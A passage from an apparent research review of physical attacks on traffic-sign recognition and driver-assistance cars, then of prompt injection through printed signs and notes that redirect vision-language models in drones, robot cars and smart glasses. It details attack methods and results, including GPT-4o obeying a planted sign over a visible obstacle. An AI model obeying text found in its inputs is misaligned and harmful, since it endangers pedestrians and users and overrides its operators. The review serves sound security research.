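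The objection didn't hold for long as a general defence. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (December 2017), three of the four Illinois researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, presented a pattern that fooled both detectors, including as a physical object. They called the result surprising and noted that it took large changes to the image. Eykholt and colleagues also reported an improved RP2 that attacked detectors without cropping. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes other attacks, on Faster R-CNN, that applied the averaging to the detector's own candidate boxes. A pattern tuned this way has to work wherever the detector places its box, which answers the objection directly.

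The Illinois group was right about the signs that existed in October 2017, but the car's movement turned out to be one more condition that attackers could include in the average. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking across frames made attacks harder, but that carefully made examples could still deceive the system.

### Posters that look like signs only to a machine

An appearing attack needs only a surface beside the road, but early versions looked like coloured noise and often worked on just one model. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, to remove both weaknesses. Their method, DiffSign, produces pictures that resemble graffiti or advertisements. It adjusts the model's inputs, rather than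 individual pixels, until a detector finds a sign in the picture.

The team printed posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from 30 metres away down to close range, at several angles. The camera had the same focal length and resolution as those in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving system. The share of frames in which the detector reported the false sign was 83.3% overall, but it depended heavily on the sign and the light:

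| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

The researchers tuned the posters to one version of YOLO and tested the false stop sign on six other detectors, from straight ahead on a sunny day. The attack's average success rate ranged from 64% to 100%. It was lowest against YOLO v4, which detected the poster as a stop sign in every frame within 5 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres.

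In a separate test, the images were pasted onto 1,000 photographs at random sizes and angles. An older attack that changes individual pixels fooled the model it was made for 98.6% of the time and seven others between 0.5% and 20.4% of the time. DiffSign's success rate averaged 82.7% across the same eight models. But against a detector called DETR, it succeeded 42% of the time in these composites and 99% of the time outdoors. Such a large difference for the same attack and model is a reason to distrust any success rate quoted without its test conditions.

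Some people also saw real signs in the posters. When the researchers asked 121 participants whether a picture contained a real sign of the target type, 21% said yes for DiffSign and 90% for a genuine sign. 41% thought the DiffSign image was likely to appear in daily life. In a further test, the generated images lacked the word STOP, and people recognised a stop sign in only 19% of them, while the model did in 82%. The model seems to rely much more on the sign's shape and colour than on its word, so it can still recognise a sign when the features people look for are missing.

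Filters that look for suspicious patches can weaken attacks that use such posters, but they can also stop the detector from finding genuine signs. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With NAPGuard, the detector still found 97% of genuine signs, but the attack succeeded 83% of the time, so the filter gave almost no protection. These posters are hard to filter out because they have few of the visual oddities that such filters look for.

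A third defence, ContraNet, checks whether the meaning of the picture fits the label. It caught the posters without text but missed those with text, even text that might mean nothing to a person. Ma and colleagues suggest training models to give more weight to a sign's wording, which would force an attacker to make the poster look more like a real sign to people too.

### Patches along the edge of a sign

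Drivers easily notice stickers across the middle of a sign because they look there for the number or symbol. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, put their pattern in a thin ring around the sign's edge and matched its colours and texture to the sign. On average, the ring covered less than a tenth of the image.

The researchers first altered 265 image files covering 53 types of sign. They attacked four classifiers with full knowledge of each model, and the best success rates ranged from 80% to 92%. They then printed signs on A4 paper and photographed them by phone in daylight. They took 18 photographs for each type of sign, at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four models labelled the unaltered prints correctly. The altered prints fooled the model they were made for in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43.3%,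 46.7% and 51.7%. The attack succeeded less often as the distance grew.

This is a careful comparison with a good control, but it repeats the conditions that the Illinois group criticised eight years earlier. The researchers cropped every photograph before a classifier labelled it, so no detector had to find the sign. They also tested at short distances. A sign on A4 paper at 1.5 metres fills about as much of the view as a full-size sign at five or six metres, and a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop. The experiment shows that small changes at the edge can alter a classifier's answer, but it has no data from the distances at which a car would decide whether to brake.

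### Attacks with light

An attacker can also change a sign's appearance without touching it. Ji and colleagues review attacks that cast a pattern onto the sign with a projector or laser, and others that use reflected light or shadows. Infrared light can create a pattern that a camera registers but people can't see. Such attacks leave no trace once the light is off, but most need special equipment and suitable lighting, and daylight easily washes out a weak projection.

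Casting a shadow on a sign is the cheapest variant of the attack. Ji and colleagues compared attacks on image files and found a shadow about as effective as their edge patches, although it changed pixels three times as much on average. A driver may still give a shadow less attention than a sticker, because shadows fall on signs every day.

The newest light attack targets the camera instead of the sign. Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession, with short exposures for bright areas and long ones for dark areas, and merge them into one. Merging works only if the light stays steady between exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a pulsed lamp at the camera so that some exposures received more of its light than others. Like laser pulses aimed at a lidar, this interferes with the sensor rather than planting a cue, but it could hide a real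 one.

The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, with a 2-watt lamp 2 metres away, and compared pulsed light with steady light of matched strength. An iPhone 16 Pro lost at least 80% of its image brightness in 50% of frames, and a Wyze security camera did so in 33.7%. The Wyze camera also switched on its night lighting in all 10 trials with pulses, and in none of the 20 trials with steady or randomly timed light. Compared with steady light, pulses did not darken the images from four other cameras this much, and several became brighter. The seventh camera, a control that does not merge exposures of different lengths, lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, so pulsed light can disturb ordinary cameras too.

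The eighth camera belonged to a comma 3X, an add-on device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The researchers mounted it in a parked car and placed the lamp 3 metres in front of it. In 23% of 100 frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness. The area around a speed-limit sign became brighter, never darker, with glare nearby, so this experiment is not evidence that pulsed light makes a system misread signs.

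OpenPilot's display showed a blocked path when an object was ahead and the lamp was off, but no path when the lamp was pulsing. Domeke and colleagues recorded only the camera images and the display, so they do not claim that detection or control failed. In their simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres and was weak in daylight, which makes a moving car a much harder target than a parked one.

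Another experiment tested a remedy, a filter that compares the brightness of the exposures and leaves out one that doesn't fit. In 756 simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The typical brightness error fell from 60% to 13%. But the test corrupted only the long exposure, and a sudden harmless change of light could also make the filter discard good data. The unoptimised program took about 0.11 seconds per picture, roughly twice the interval between frames on a camera that records 20 a second.

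### From misread frames to a braking car

Experiments like these can show that a particular model gives a wrong answer under stated conditions. When the same model labels the unaltered sign correctly from the same spot, as in the tests by Eykholt and by Ji, the pattern is almost certainly the cause. The experiments can also refute general claims of safety, such as the claim that a car's movement will spoil any pattern. But they don't measure what a vehicle does, and in 2017 both sides guessed. The RP2 team expected a car to take a majority vote over its frames, which would make a success rate above 80% seem enough to mislead it. The Illinois group expected a car to stay safe if it read the sign correctly in most frames.

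Wang and colleagues showed in a 2023 simulation that the outcome of a hiding attack depends more on where in the approach the model errs than on how many frames it gets wrong. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern for appearing attacks. They tested their false stop sign in a driving simulator ten times from varied starting positions, and the car stopped unnecessarily every time. It never stopped for any of the three rival attacks, including the older one that had fooled its own model in 98.6% of composites. The researchers attribute this to range. Outdoors, that attack worked only from about 15 metres, too late to influence the car's decision, while DiffSign worked from as far as 30 metres.

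An appearing attack has to start working while the car still has room to react. A laboratory paper that reports success by distance, as Ma and colleagues do, is more useful for judging the danger to a car than one that gives a single average.

Ten simulated runs are too few to show that an attack always works, since one that worked in 74% of encounters would still succeed in all ten runs about once in twenty such tests. The results also depend on the tracker and planner that the researchers chose. Ma and colleagues suggest that a car retaining signs for a long time would accept their false stop sign every time, even at night, but they infer this from the frame rates rather than measuring it. Carmakers' software may retain signs differently or combine the camera with a map, so the team also drove two production cars past its posters.

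## Tests on cars that are on sale

Researchers choose the tracker and planner in a simulator, but a production car comes with its maker's own. A test on a production car therefore shows how the maker's system responds to a planted cue, even though the software is closed. The early tests were demonstrations on single vehicles, mostly Teslas. One team later drove several makers' cars past the same set of altered signs, and its results suggest that the early demonstrations were less typical than they seemed.

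### Stickers on the road

Keen Lab, a security team at the Chinese company Tencent, made a Tesla steer into the lane for oncoming traffic by putting three small stickers on the road. The car was a Model S 75 with version 2.5 of the hardware for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot Hack Raises New Self-Driving Car Concerns*. The team's own summary, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), doesn't give the number of runs or the success rate, so the test shows that the attack could work but not how often.

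The stickers worked because the car was good at finding worn lane lines. Leftlane News' *Researchers use 'small stickers' on road to send Tesla Autopilot off course* reports that the team first judged the lane recognition to be robust, presumably because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines. Real lines wear away, so a car that needed perfect ones would keep losing its lane. Accepting a few fragments as a line reduces misses, but it also lets a few stickers pass as a line, a kind of false alarm that ordinary roads rarely produce.

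The car did not check the false line against any other evidence. According to the lab's report, as quoted by Boing Boing (2019), it based its steering decision only on what the camera recognised as a lane. The researchers suggested that the car should detect when a lane leads into oncoming traffic and ignore that lane.

The same project produced two other results that press coverage sometimes confused with this one. An image on a television in front of the windscreen switched on the automatic wipers, and the team steered a car with a gamepad after breaking into its computer. CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot* attributes the wrong-lane steering to a firmware vulnerability that gave outsiders remote control. The lab's full report states that the lane attack needed no break-in. However, the researchers had reverse-engineered the software beforehand, so they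 knew far more about it than an ordinary person putting tape on a road would.

Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. But its chief executive, Elon Musk, publicly called the research "solid work", the South China Morning Post reported.

### Tape on a speed limit sign

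The security company McAfee spent 18 months studying a different cue. Its paper *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes tests on a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X. Both cars had first-generation Autopilot hardware, with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye built around the EyeQ3 chip.

The team began with stickers that it had tuned against its own webcam classifier, and these also fooled the Mobileye camera almost at once. It then removed stickers one by one to find the point where the attack stopped working, but never reached it. The Mobileye camera was easier to fool than the webcam classifier, and still read a 35 mph sign as 85 with a single short strip of black tape on the first digit.

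Next the researchers looked for a way the misreading could move the car. They found a feature that let the driver set the cruise control to the detected speed limit by tapping a lever twice. With the altered sign in view, the car set its target speed to 85 mph and began to accelerate. By McAfee's account, the driver braked well before the car reached that speed. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says that both cars sped up by 50 mph, but that figure is only the difference between the real limit and the false one. The acceleration seemed to happen only the first time the driver engaged the cruise control this way. McAfee published a list of its tests separately, and its article calls the misreading highly reproducible without giving a rate.

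McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the results in September and October 2019. Neither company announced plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said newer versions of its camera handled such signs. A 2020 vehicle with the latest version read the altered sign correctly in what McAfee calls very limited testing. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, according to Fortune (2020), and its newest cars at the time did not appear to read speed limit signs.

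Mobileye also told MIT Technology Review that the altered sign could fool a person into reading 85, and that it did not regard this as an attack. McAfee says that many people who saw the sign did not realise it had been changed. Both statements can be true, since a person who notices nothing odd may have read either number. If Mobileye is right, the tape is an example of the problem that Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits, where a small stroke can turn one digit into another. But 85 mph is an implausible limit for a 35 mph road, and Mobileye said that self-driving cars would use crowdsourced maps as well as cameras.

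### Phantoms on roads and billboards

A third group used cues that disappeared before anyone could inspect them. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) defined a "phantom" as a flat image, projected or shown on a screen, that a driver-assistance system mistakes for a real object. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware (2.5 and 3) and the Mobileye 630, a device that only warns the driver.

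For one test the researchers closed a road at night and projected a human figure onto it. The Tesla, approaching on cruise control at 18 mph, braked to 14 mph. The Mobileye device reported false speed limits when the researchers projected signs onto trees and other surfaces.

*Demo* (2021), by Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, describes the best-known test. The researchers inserted a stop sign for half a second into a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube and played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road. A Tesla driving on Autopilot detected the sign in the corner of the screen and stopped. The television stood in for a hacked internet-connected billboard. Nobody tried the attack on a full-size billboard or at motorway speed.

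Accounts of this research give three different durations, which belong to different things:

| Duration | System | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 125 milliseconds | Mobileye 630 | How long an image had to appear to fool the device |
| 0.42 seconds | Tesla Model X | How long an image had to appear to fool the car reliably |
| 500 milliseconds | Tesla Model X, hardware 3 | How long the stop sign stayed on screen in the advertisement |

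*Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a WIRED article on Ben-Gurion University's website, and *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* (Moiseev, 2021) both report that an image had to appear for 125 milliseconds to fool Mobileye and about 400 to fool Tesla. The Tesla figure comes from a test in which the researchers projected stop signs for varying times onto a screen two metres in front of the car. Confusion over the figures starts with the group's own project page, where the summary line says that a 125-millisecond stop sign stopped the Tesla. That contradicts the group's paper on the demonstration and is well below the time the car needed in the screen test.

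These durations measure the confirmation delay in products on sale. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and about 7 metres in 0.42 seconds. A one-second delay would have made the car ignore the half-second stop sign, but the car would have travelled nearly 17 metres in that time. An attacker could leave the sign on screen for longer, but the driver and others on the road would then be more likely to see it.

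The Model X braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid pedestrian where the projection was. Nassi and colleagues think this is probably a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which the camera's detection is enough even if other sensors don't confirm it. Nassi told WIRED that a system which ignored everything the other sensors had not confirmed would probably have some accidents. Charlie Miller, then in charge of vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, countered that lidar would have exposed the phantoms and that such attacks would not work on most truly autonomous cars. Nassi's group had not tested any car with lidar. Miller's argument is convincing for the pedestrian, because lidar would have measured an empty road, but weaker for the stop sign, because real stop signs are also flat.

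Tesla replied to the researchers, much as it had to Keen Lab, that Autopilot is for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. Mirsky answered that people don't use it that way. Neither side had measured whether a driver could step in fast enough, and the demonstrations didn't test this, because the person at the wheel knew what was about to happen. An alert driver also helps more against some attacks than others. Someone who feels the car speeding up towards 85 mph has several seconds to brake. But if the car stops suddenly for a sign flashed on a billboard, the car behind may hit it before anyone can press the accelerator.

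### Three published attacks on four recent cars

These tests did not show whether the attacks would work on other makers' cars. Wang and colleagues examined this question for hiding attacks in the 2024 study that found the long sign memory. Two earlier papers had tested laboratory sign attacks on production vehicles, each using one model and one attempt per attack.

The team borrowed or rented four cars of model year 2023 or 2024. To protect the makers, it labelled the cars C1 to C4 and disclosed only that they were four of these five models: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 only speed limit signs, and C2 both, which gave five pairings of a car with a type of sign.

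The researchers used three attacks against each pairing. The inventors of these attacks had shown that they transferred to unfamiliar models on physical signs. One was RP2, the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The paper calls the other two SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. It made two versions of each attack, one tuned to YOLO v5 and the other to Faster R-CNN, both open models. With five pairings, this made 30 combinations, and the team ran each three times.

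The tests took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. A car started about 50 metres from the sign, too far away to detect it, and drove past at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The car needed to display a stop sign before passing it, and a 25 mph limit at the moment of passing, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

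The version of RP2 tuned to Faster R-CNN and the version of SIB tuned to YOLO v5 each succeeded against C2's recognition of stop signs in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed in every run, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models that the attacks were not tuned to. FTE, which had the highest reported rate at 89.8%, failed against every car.

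Faulty copies of the attacks probably don't explain the drop from 51.6% to 6.67%. Against the models they were made for, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE came within three percentage points of the original results, and the rebuilt SIB did much better than the original. But the first figure is a model-level rate on academic models, while the second is a system-level rate on commercial ones. Some of the drop could come from the stricter measure and some from the cars' better recognition models, and the experiment can't separate the two.

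The risk also varied between cars, which the average does not show. The measured risk was zero for the C3, but the C2 missed two of the six altered stop signs every time, although RP2 had transferred to unfamiliar academic models less than 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues can only guess why a commercial system would be easier to fool than an academic one. It may use an older model, because carmakers take a long time to adopt new designs, or the maker may have tuned it to reduce false alarms. If the second guess is right, the C2 is an example of the trade-off in a production car, because a system that reacts only to very clean stop signs will miss one with stickers on it.

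Before testing the attacks, the team drove each car past unaltered signs to check that it could read them, and the cars displayed the signs in all 15 runs. These signs had no official standing. Researchers had put them up on a car park roof, where no map could have listed them. An attacker with a good copy of a stop sign would have got the same result, and more reliably than with the sophisticated patterns, which together fooled the cars in 6 of 90 runs.

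### How far the results reach

Three runs per combination is a small sample. An attack that worked half the time would still fail all three runs in one test out of eight. Three failures out of three are statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 63%, and three successes with one as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate what three runs can show when they argue that identical results leave nothing for a significance test to measure. The low overall rate is more secure because it rests on all 90 runs. More runs were hard to fit in, since testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and 30 runs per sign would have lasted well beyond the hours of steady sunlight.

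A slower car has more time to get a clear view of a sign. Covering the last 30 metres takes over 13 seconds at 5 mph and just over two at 30 mph. Suppose an attack hides the sign in 90% of one-second stretches, independently of each other, and the car needs only one clear stretch to store the sign. The attack would then succeed in 79% of encounters at 30 mph and in 24% at 5 mph. The safety rule that kept the tests slow therefore probably made the cars look more resistant to hiding attacks than they would be on a road.

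The tests also don't show what happens in rain, at dusk or at night. The paper's estimate that its results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023 is generous, because it adds up the sales of all five candidate brands, although the team tested only four, and assumes that one model represents its whole brand. If the untested car was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19%.

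### Why a remembered sign favours the forger

Wang and colleagues suggest that sign memory may be a major reason why the hiding attacks failed. C2, C3 and C4 had the long memory. They also use this memory for their speed limit display, because a car that shows a new limit only when it passes the sign has to store the number until then.

The test results only partly fit this explanation. C1 lacked the long memory, yet it resisted all six altered stop signs. C2 had the long memory and was the only car that any attack fooled. Memory can't be the whole reason, and C1's resistance must have come mostly from its recognition model.

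The logic of memory holds all the same. The two formulas given earlier assumed the same chance of success in every stretch of the approach. If the chances differ, from *x*₁ in the first stretch to *x*ₘ in the last, the success rates become:

hiding: *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₘ  appearing: 1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) … (1 − *x*ₘ)

The paper proves that when both attacks have the same chance of success in each stretch, the second rate (success in at least one stretch) is never below the first (success in every stretch). This holds even if the stretches are not independent, because an attack that succeeds in every stretch has also succeeded in at least one. The two rates are equal only if each attempt either succeeds in every stretch or fails in every stretch.

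To see how memory would affect published attacks, the team printed altered stop signs and measured outdoors how often each one went undetected by its target model. They then put these rates into the formula and averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Attack | Frames with the sign hidden, 0–30 m | Hidden at 5–10 m | Hidden at 15–20 m | Hidden at 25–30 m | Calculated encounters with the sign never stored |
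|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 65.4% | 100% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 99.2% | 100% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 57.1% | 3.1% | 74.5% | 5.2% |

The last column shows low success rates for RP2 and FTE, even when the attacker knows the model. Its formula counts an attack as a failure if the car stores the sign at any point before passing it, including the final few metres. That is suitable for a car that only displays the sign, but too lenient for one that has to brake. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so first detecting a stop sign 8 metres away is too late. RP2 fails mostly at close range. Applying the formula only to distances between 15 and 30 metres at 30 mph gives a success rate of about 65% for RP2 and 99% for SIB. FTE's rate stays low because it hardly ever hides the sign between 15 and 20 metres.

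These higher figures are upper bounds, because they apply to an attacker who knows the model and leave out any detection beyond 30 metres. In the 2023 simulation by Wang, Luo and colleagues, a car with only a short memory still stopped under every published attack. But memory protects against hiding only if the car gets a clear view early enough, and the 6.6% figure doesn't show that it does.

Timing has the opposite effect for a false sign, because early detection gives the car more time to react to it. Wang and colleagues applied the same calculation to an appearing attack designed by the team behind SIB. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the hiding attack looked about three times as effective as the appearing attack if measured frame by frame. With memory included, the appearing attack was more effective, at 87.6% compared with 45.1% for hiding. Against models that the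 attacks were not made for, the figures were 64.2% for appearing and 12.4% for hiding.

Memory also makes the attacker's skill less important, because a crude poster that works for a moment somewhere on the approach does nearly as well as a refined one. Combining a long-range pattern with a short-range one raised the average per-frame success of an RP2 poster by 22 percentage points, but raised its system-level success only from 98.2% to 100%.

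The team calculated these appearing rates from academic models and did not drive the four cars past false posters. Two measurements on production vehicles are consistent with the calculations. The Tesla in the billboard test reacted to a stop sign that was visible for half a second, and three of the four cars in the later study had the long memory. A car with both traits could keep reacting to a sign in an advertisement long after it had left the screen. None of the tests described here showed this, and the Tesla and the three anonymous cars may well use different software.

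A car may read an altered sign such as McAfee's as 85 from one distance and as 35 from another. Wang and colleagues work out how the attack would depend on which reading the car keeps. If the car keeps the first reading, the attack only has to work at long range, where the digits look smallest. If a later reading replaces an earlier one, the attack has to work in the last stretch before the sign, where the camera has its best view. For speed limits, replacing the old reading seems clearly safer, since the new limit doesn't apply until the car reaches the sign. Replacing it doesn't help with stop signs, because the car has to start braking before the camera gets its best view.

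Memory also makes false signs harder to defend against than hidden ones. If an attack hides a sign, a filter has to restore it in only one stretch, because the car then keeps it in memory. But the filter has to reject a false sign in every stretch. If it does so 90% of the time in each of five independent stretches, the false sign still enters memory in 41% of encounters.

A car could instead delete a stored sign whenever it has a clear view of the sign's position and detects nothing there. The three cars apparently don't do this, at least while parked. Doing so would remove a billboard's stop sign as soon as the advertisement stopped showing it. But it would also let a hiding attack work after the car had read a real sign correctly, because a patch that made the sign undetectable for a moment could cause the car to delete it.

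## Experiments on machines that read and obey text

A machine that runs on a vision-language model can read any sentence in its view, unlike the sign recognisers in production cars. Several teams have used small robots, simulated drones and photographs to measure how often such machines also obey what they read. None of the studies described here tested a production car.

### How words in a picture compete with the operator's words

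A vision-language model converts an image and the operator's written instruction into the same kind of data. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, a tokenizer does the same to the instruction, and a language model processes both together to produce the answer (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025, *CHAI*). The words on a sign therefore reach the language model in the same sequence as the operator's words. The model can often distinguish the words that came from the picture, but nothing in this design forces it to give them less weight.

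Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, credit Goh and colleagues with showing in 2021 that text laid over an image could override its classification by CLIP, an earlier model that matches images with descriptions. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It could only make CLIP give a wrong label, but newer models write plans and commands, so text in an image can now change what a machine does.

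*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes environmental prompt injection as an attack in which the system reads text correctly but wrongly treats it as a command. Better text recognition might therefore make the attack easier. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, by contrast, worked because a network misread a stop sign.

### Signs that redirect drones and driving models

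CHAI, short for "command hijacking against embodied AI", is a method for finding signs that change a model's decision. Burbano and colleagues tried it on three tasks:

- **Landing.** A drone in trouble photographs two rooftops, and the model has to choose the one without people on it. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving.** DriveLM, a research system, asks the model a series of questions about six camera views and then asks for an action. The attacker shows a sign to make the car move off or turn while pedestrians are crossing.
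- **Tracking.** CloudTrack lets a drone search for an object described in words, such as one police force's patrol car. The attacker labels an ordinary car as that patrol car.

The landing and tracking pictures came from a simulator, and the driving pictures came from real streets. The researchers inserted the signs digitally in all three tasks.

A second language model proposed short phrases for the sign, and the program recorded which ones changed the target model's answer. Starting from about ten candidates, the program then searched for the combination of phrase and colours that worked on the most pictures. RP2 applied the same idea to a stop sign by averaging over many views of it. The attacker needs no access to the model's inner workings, but must be able to query the same model and must know the instructions the operator gave it. An outsider would often not know those instructions.

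The team tested GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The table gives the share of pictures for which each model produced the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | Model | New pictures, no sign | Pictures used to design the sign | New pictures with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
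| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

With GPT-4o, the signs worked almost as well on new pictures as on the ones used to design them. InternVL looks less vulnerable, but it was also less reliable without a sign. In the driving task it already gave the attacker's answer a third of the time, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's higher rates on new pictures to its better text recognition. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the idea that a model has to read a sign to obey it.

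A sign designed for many landing pictures worked better on new pictures than one tuned to a single picture. Tuning a separate sign to each picture raised the success rate to 84.4% on that picture but lowered it to 48.4% on new ones. SceneTAP, an earlier method that also writes text for one picture at a time, sent GPT-4o to the crowded roof in only 6.3% of cases.

The researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, this time with one clear roof and one covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed among the debris in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe. This is a system-level result, but every run repeated the same flight path over the same virtual city.

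### A printed sign in front of a robot car

For a physical test, the team used a small robot car with a front camera. They parked a second robot in its path, so the correct command was to stop. They then fixed a printed sign either to that robot or beside the path, and counted how often the model gave the command to proceed.

| Model | No sign | Sign on the robot ahead | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
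| GPT-4o | 4.28% | 87.76% | 92.50% |
| InternVL | 17.40% | 54.29% | 42.14% |

Burbano and colleagues describe success as the car moving forward and colliding. But they obtained the rates by photographing the scene in different positions and light and giving the pictures to the model, so the percentages are closer to how often the model gave the wrong command than to how often a car would collide. A moving car would take more pictures and might stop after a later one, though at short range one wrong command could be enough to cause a collision.

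The most striking result is GPT-4o's written explanation. It described a robot ahead that the vehicle could hit if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving forward was safe. The model output an instruction to proceed, although the robot should have been reason enough to stop. A brake outside the language model that reacted only to distance would not have depended on how the model weighed the robot against the sign.

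In a similar case from the driving task, GPT-4o told the car to brake for pedestrians when there was no planted sign, but when one was added, it told the car to turn left across their path and explained that this followed the traffic signals. In another example, a planted sign overrode a genuine stop sign in the same picture.

### Wording matters more than appearance

The team then removed one half of the method at a time. One version kept the optimised colours but used poorer wording, and the other kept the good wording but printed it plainly, for example in black and white.

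| Task | Model | Poorer wording, optimised colours | Good wording, plain colours | Both optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 6.3% | 25.5% | 72.8% |
| Landing | InternVL | 26.0% | 58.8% | 66.4% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 86.5% | 92.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 40.5% | 84.9% | 92.5% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 58.3% | 66.2% | 84.2% |
| Driving | InternVL | 43.1% | 50.6% | 55.2% |

Signs with good wording in plain colours worked better every time than signs with poorer wording in optimised colours. The gap was small in the driving task, probably because the poorer wording there was picked at random from the same list of promising phrases. Colour also mattered in the landing task, where optimising it nearly tripled the signs' success rate against GPT-4o. In an early trial, DriveLM ignored a sign telling it to proceed, then obeyed the same word in different colours.

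Patterns without words were much less effective. The researchers optimised a coloured patch for the landing task, using full knowledge of a third model, LLaVA. A patch covering 5.5% of the picture led LLaVA to select the wrong roof in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% did so in 40%. The comparison with text is loose because the models differed. Still, an attacker who can write a plausible sentence may need far less technical skill than one who must compute a pattern, and a defence designed to find strange-looking patches is unlikely to detect ordinary lettering.

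The signs also kept working when the team added artificial rain, and in single examples they worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. Bystanders are less likely to report a sign they can't read.

These experiments have two limits. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and developers have since released several newer generations, so the rates describe old models. The driving task also gives the language model more control than it has in most cars. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, point out that such models are still too slow for safety-critical control loops and mostly help describe and analyse road scenes.

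### Attackers who don't know the question

Ling and colleagues removed CHAI's most demanding assumption. Their attacker doesn't know what the user has asked the machine to do and can't try the attack on it beforehand. The method selects text in advance that many models read and follow, then places it where the model is likely to attend to it. The team reports success rates of 70% to 98% across ten models in simulated surroundings. On a ground vehicle with a camera, the rate was over 80%, including when distance, lighting or rotation changed and when motion blurred the image.

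With smart glasses, the wearer, not the machine, acts on the model's answer. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a blind wearer who asks whether the way ahead is safe while a planted note instructs the model to deny that there are stairs. They took photographs with smart glasses in more than 200 places and tested 12 models. Attacks succeeded up to 96% of the time in simulated settings and up to 60% in real ones. Typical rates were lower than these maxima, but the gap between them suggests that real light, distance and viewing angle still make many attacks fail. The team also used fluorescent lettering that people rarely notice, and languages that the wearer can't read.

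### Twenty paper notes and a sorting task

Optimised signs show what a skilled attacker can achieve, but Samarakoon and colleagues tested notes that anyone could write. They photographed a table with plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets, and a note just below the baskets. They told each model to put a fruit in the blue basket. Each model returned a written plan, which no robot arm carried out.

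The 20 notes fell into four categories. Some looked like ordinary labels, such as "Final collection point", and some replaced the sorting rule. Others posed as a message from the system, an operator or a safety authority, and the rest directly contradicted the command. The researchers combined each note with three arrangements of the table and three versions of the command, and repeated every combination ten times. The results table shows how often each model did what the note was meant to make it do. The category figures are averages over the three commands.

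| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| False authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

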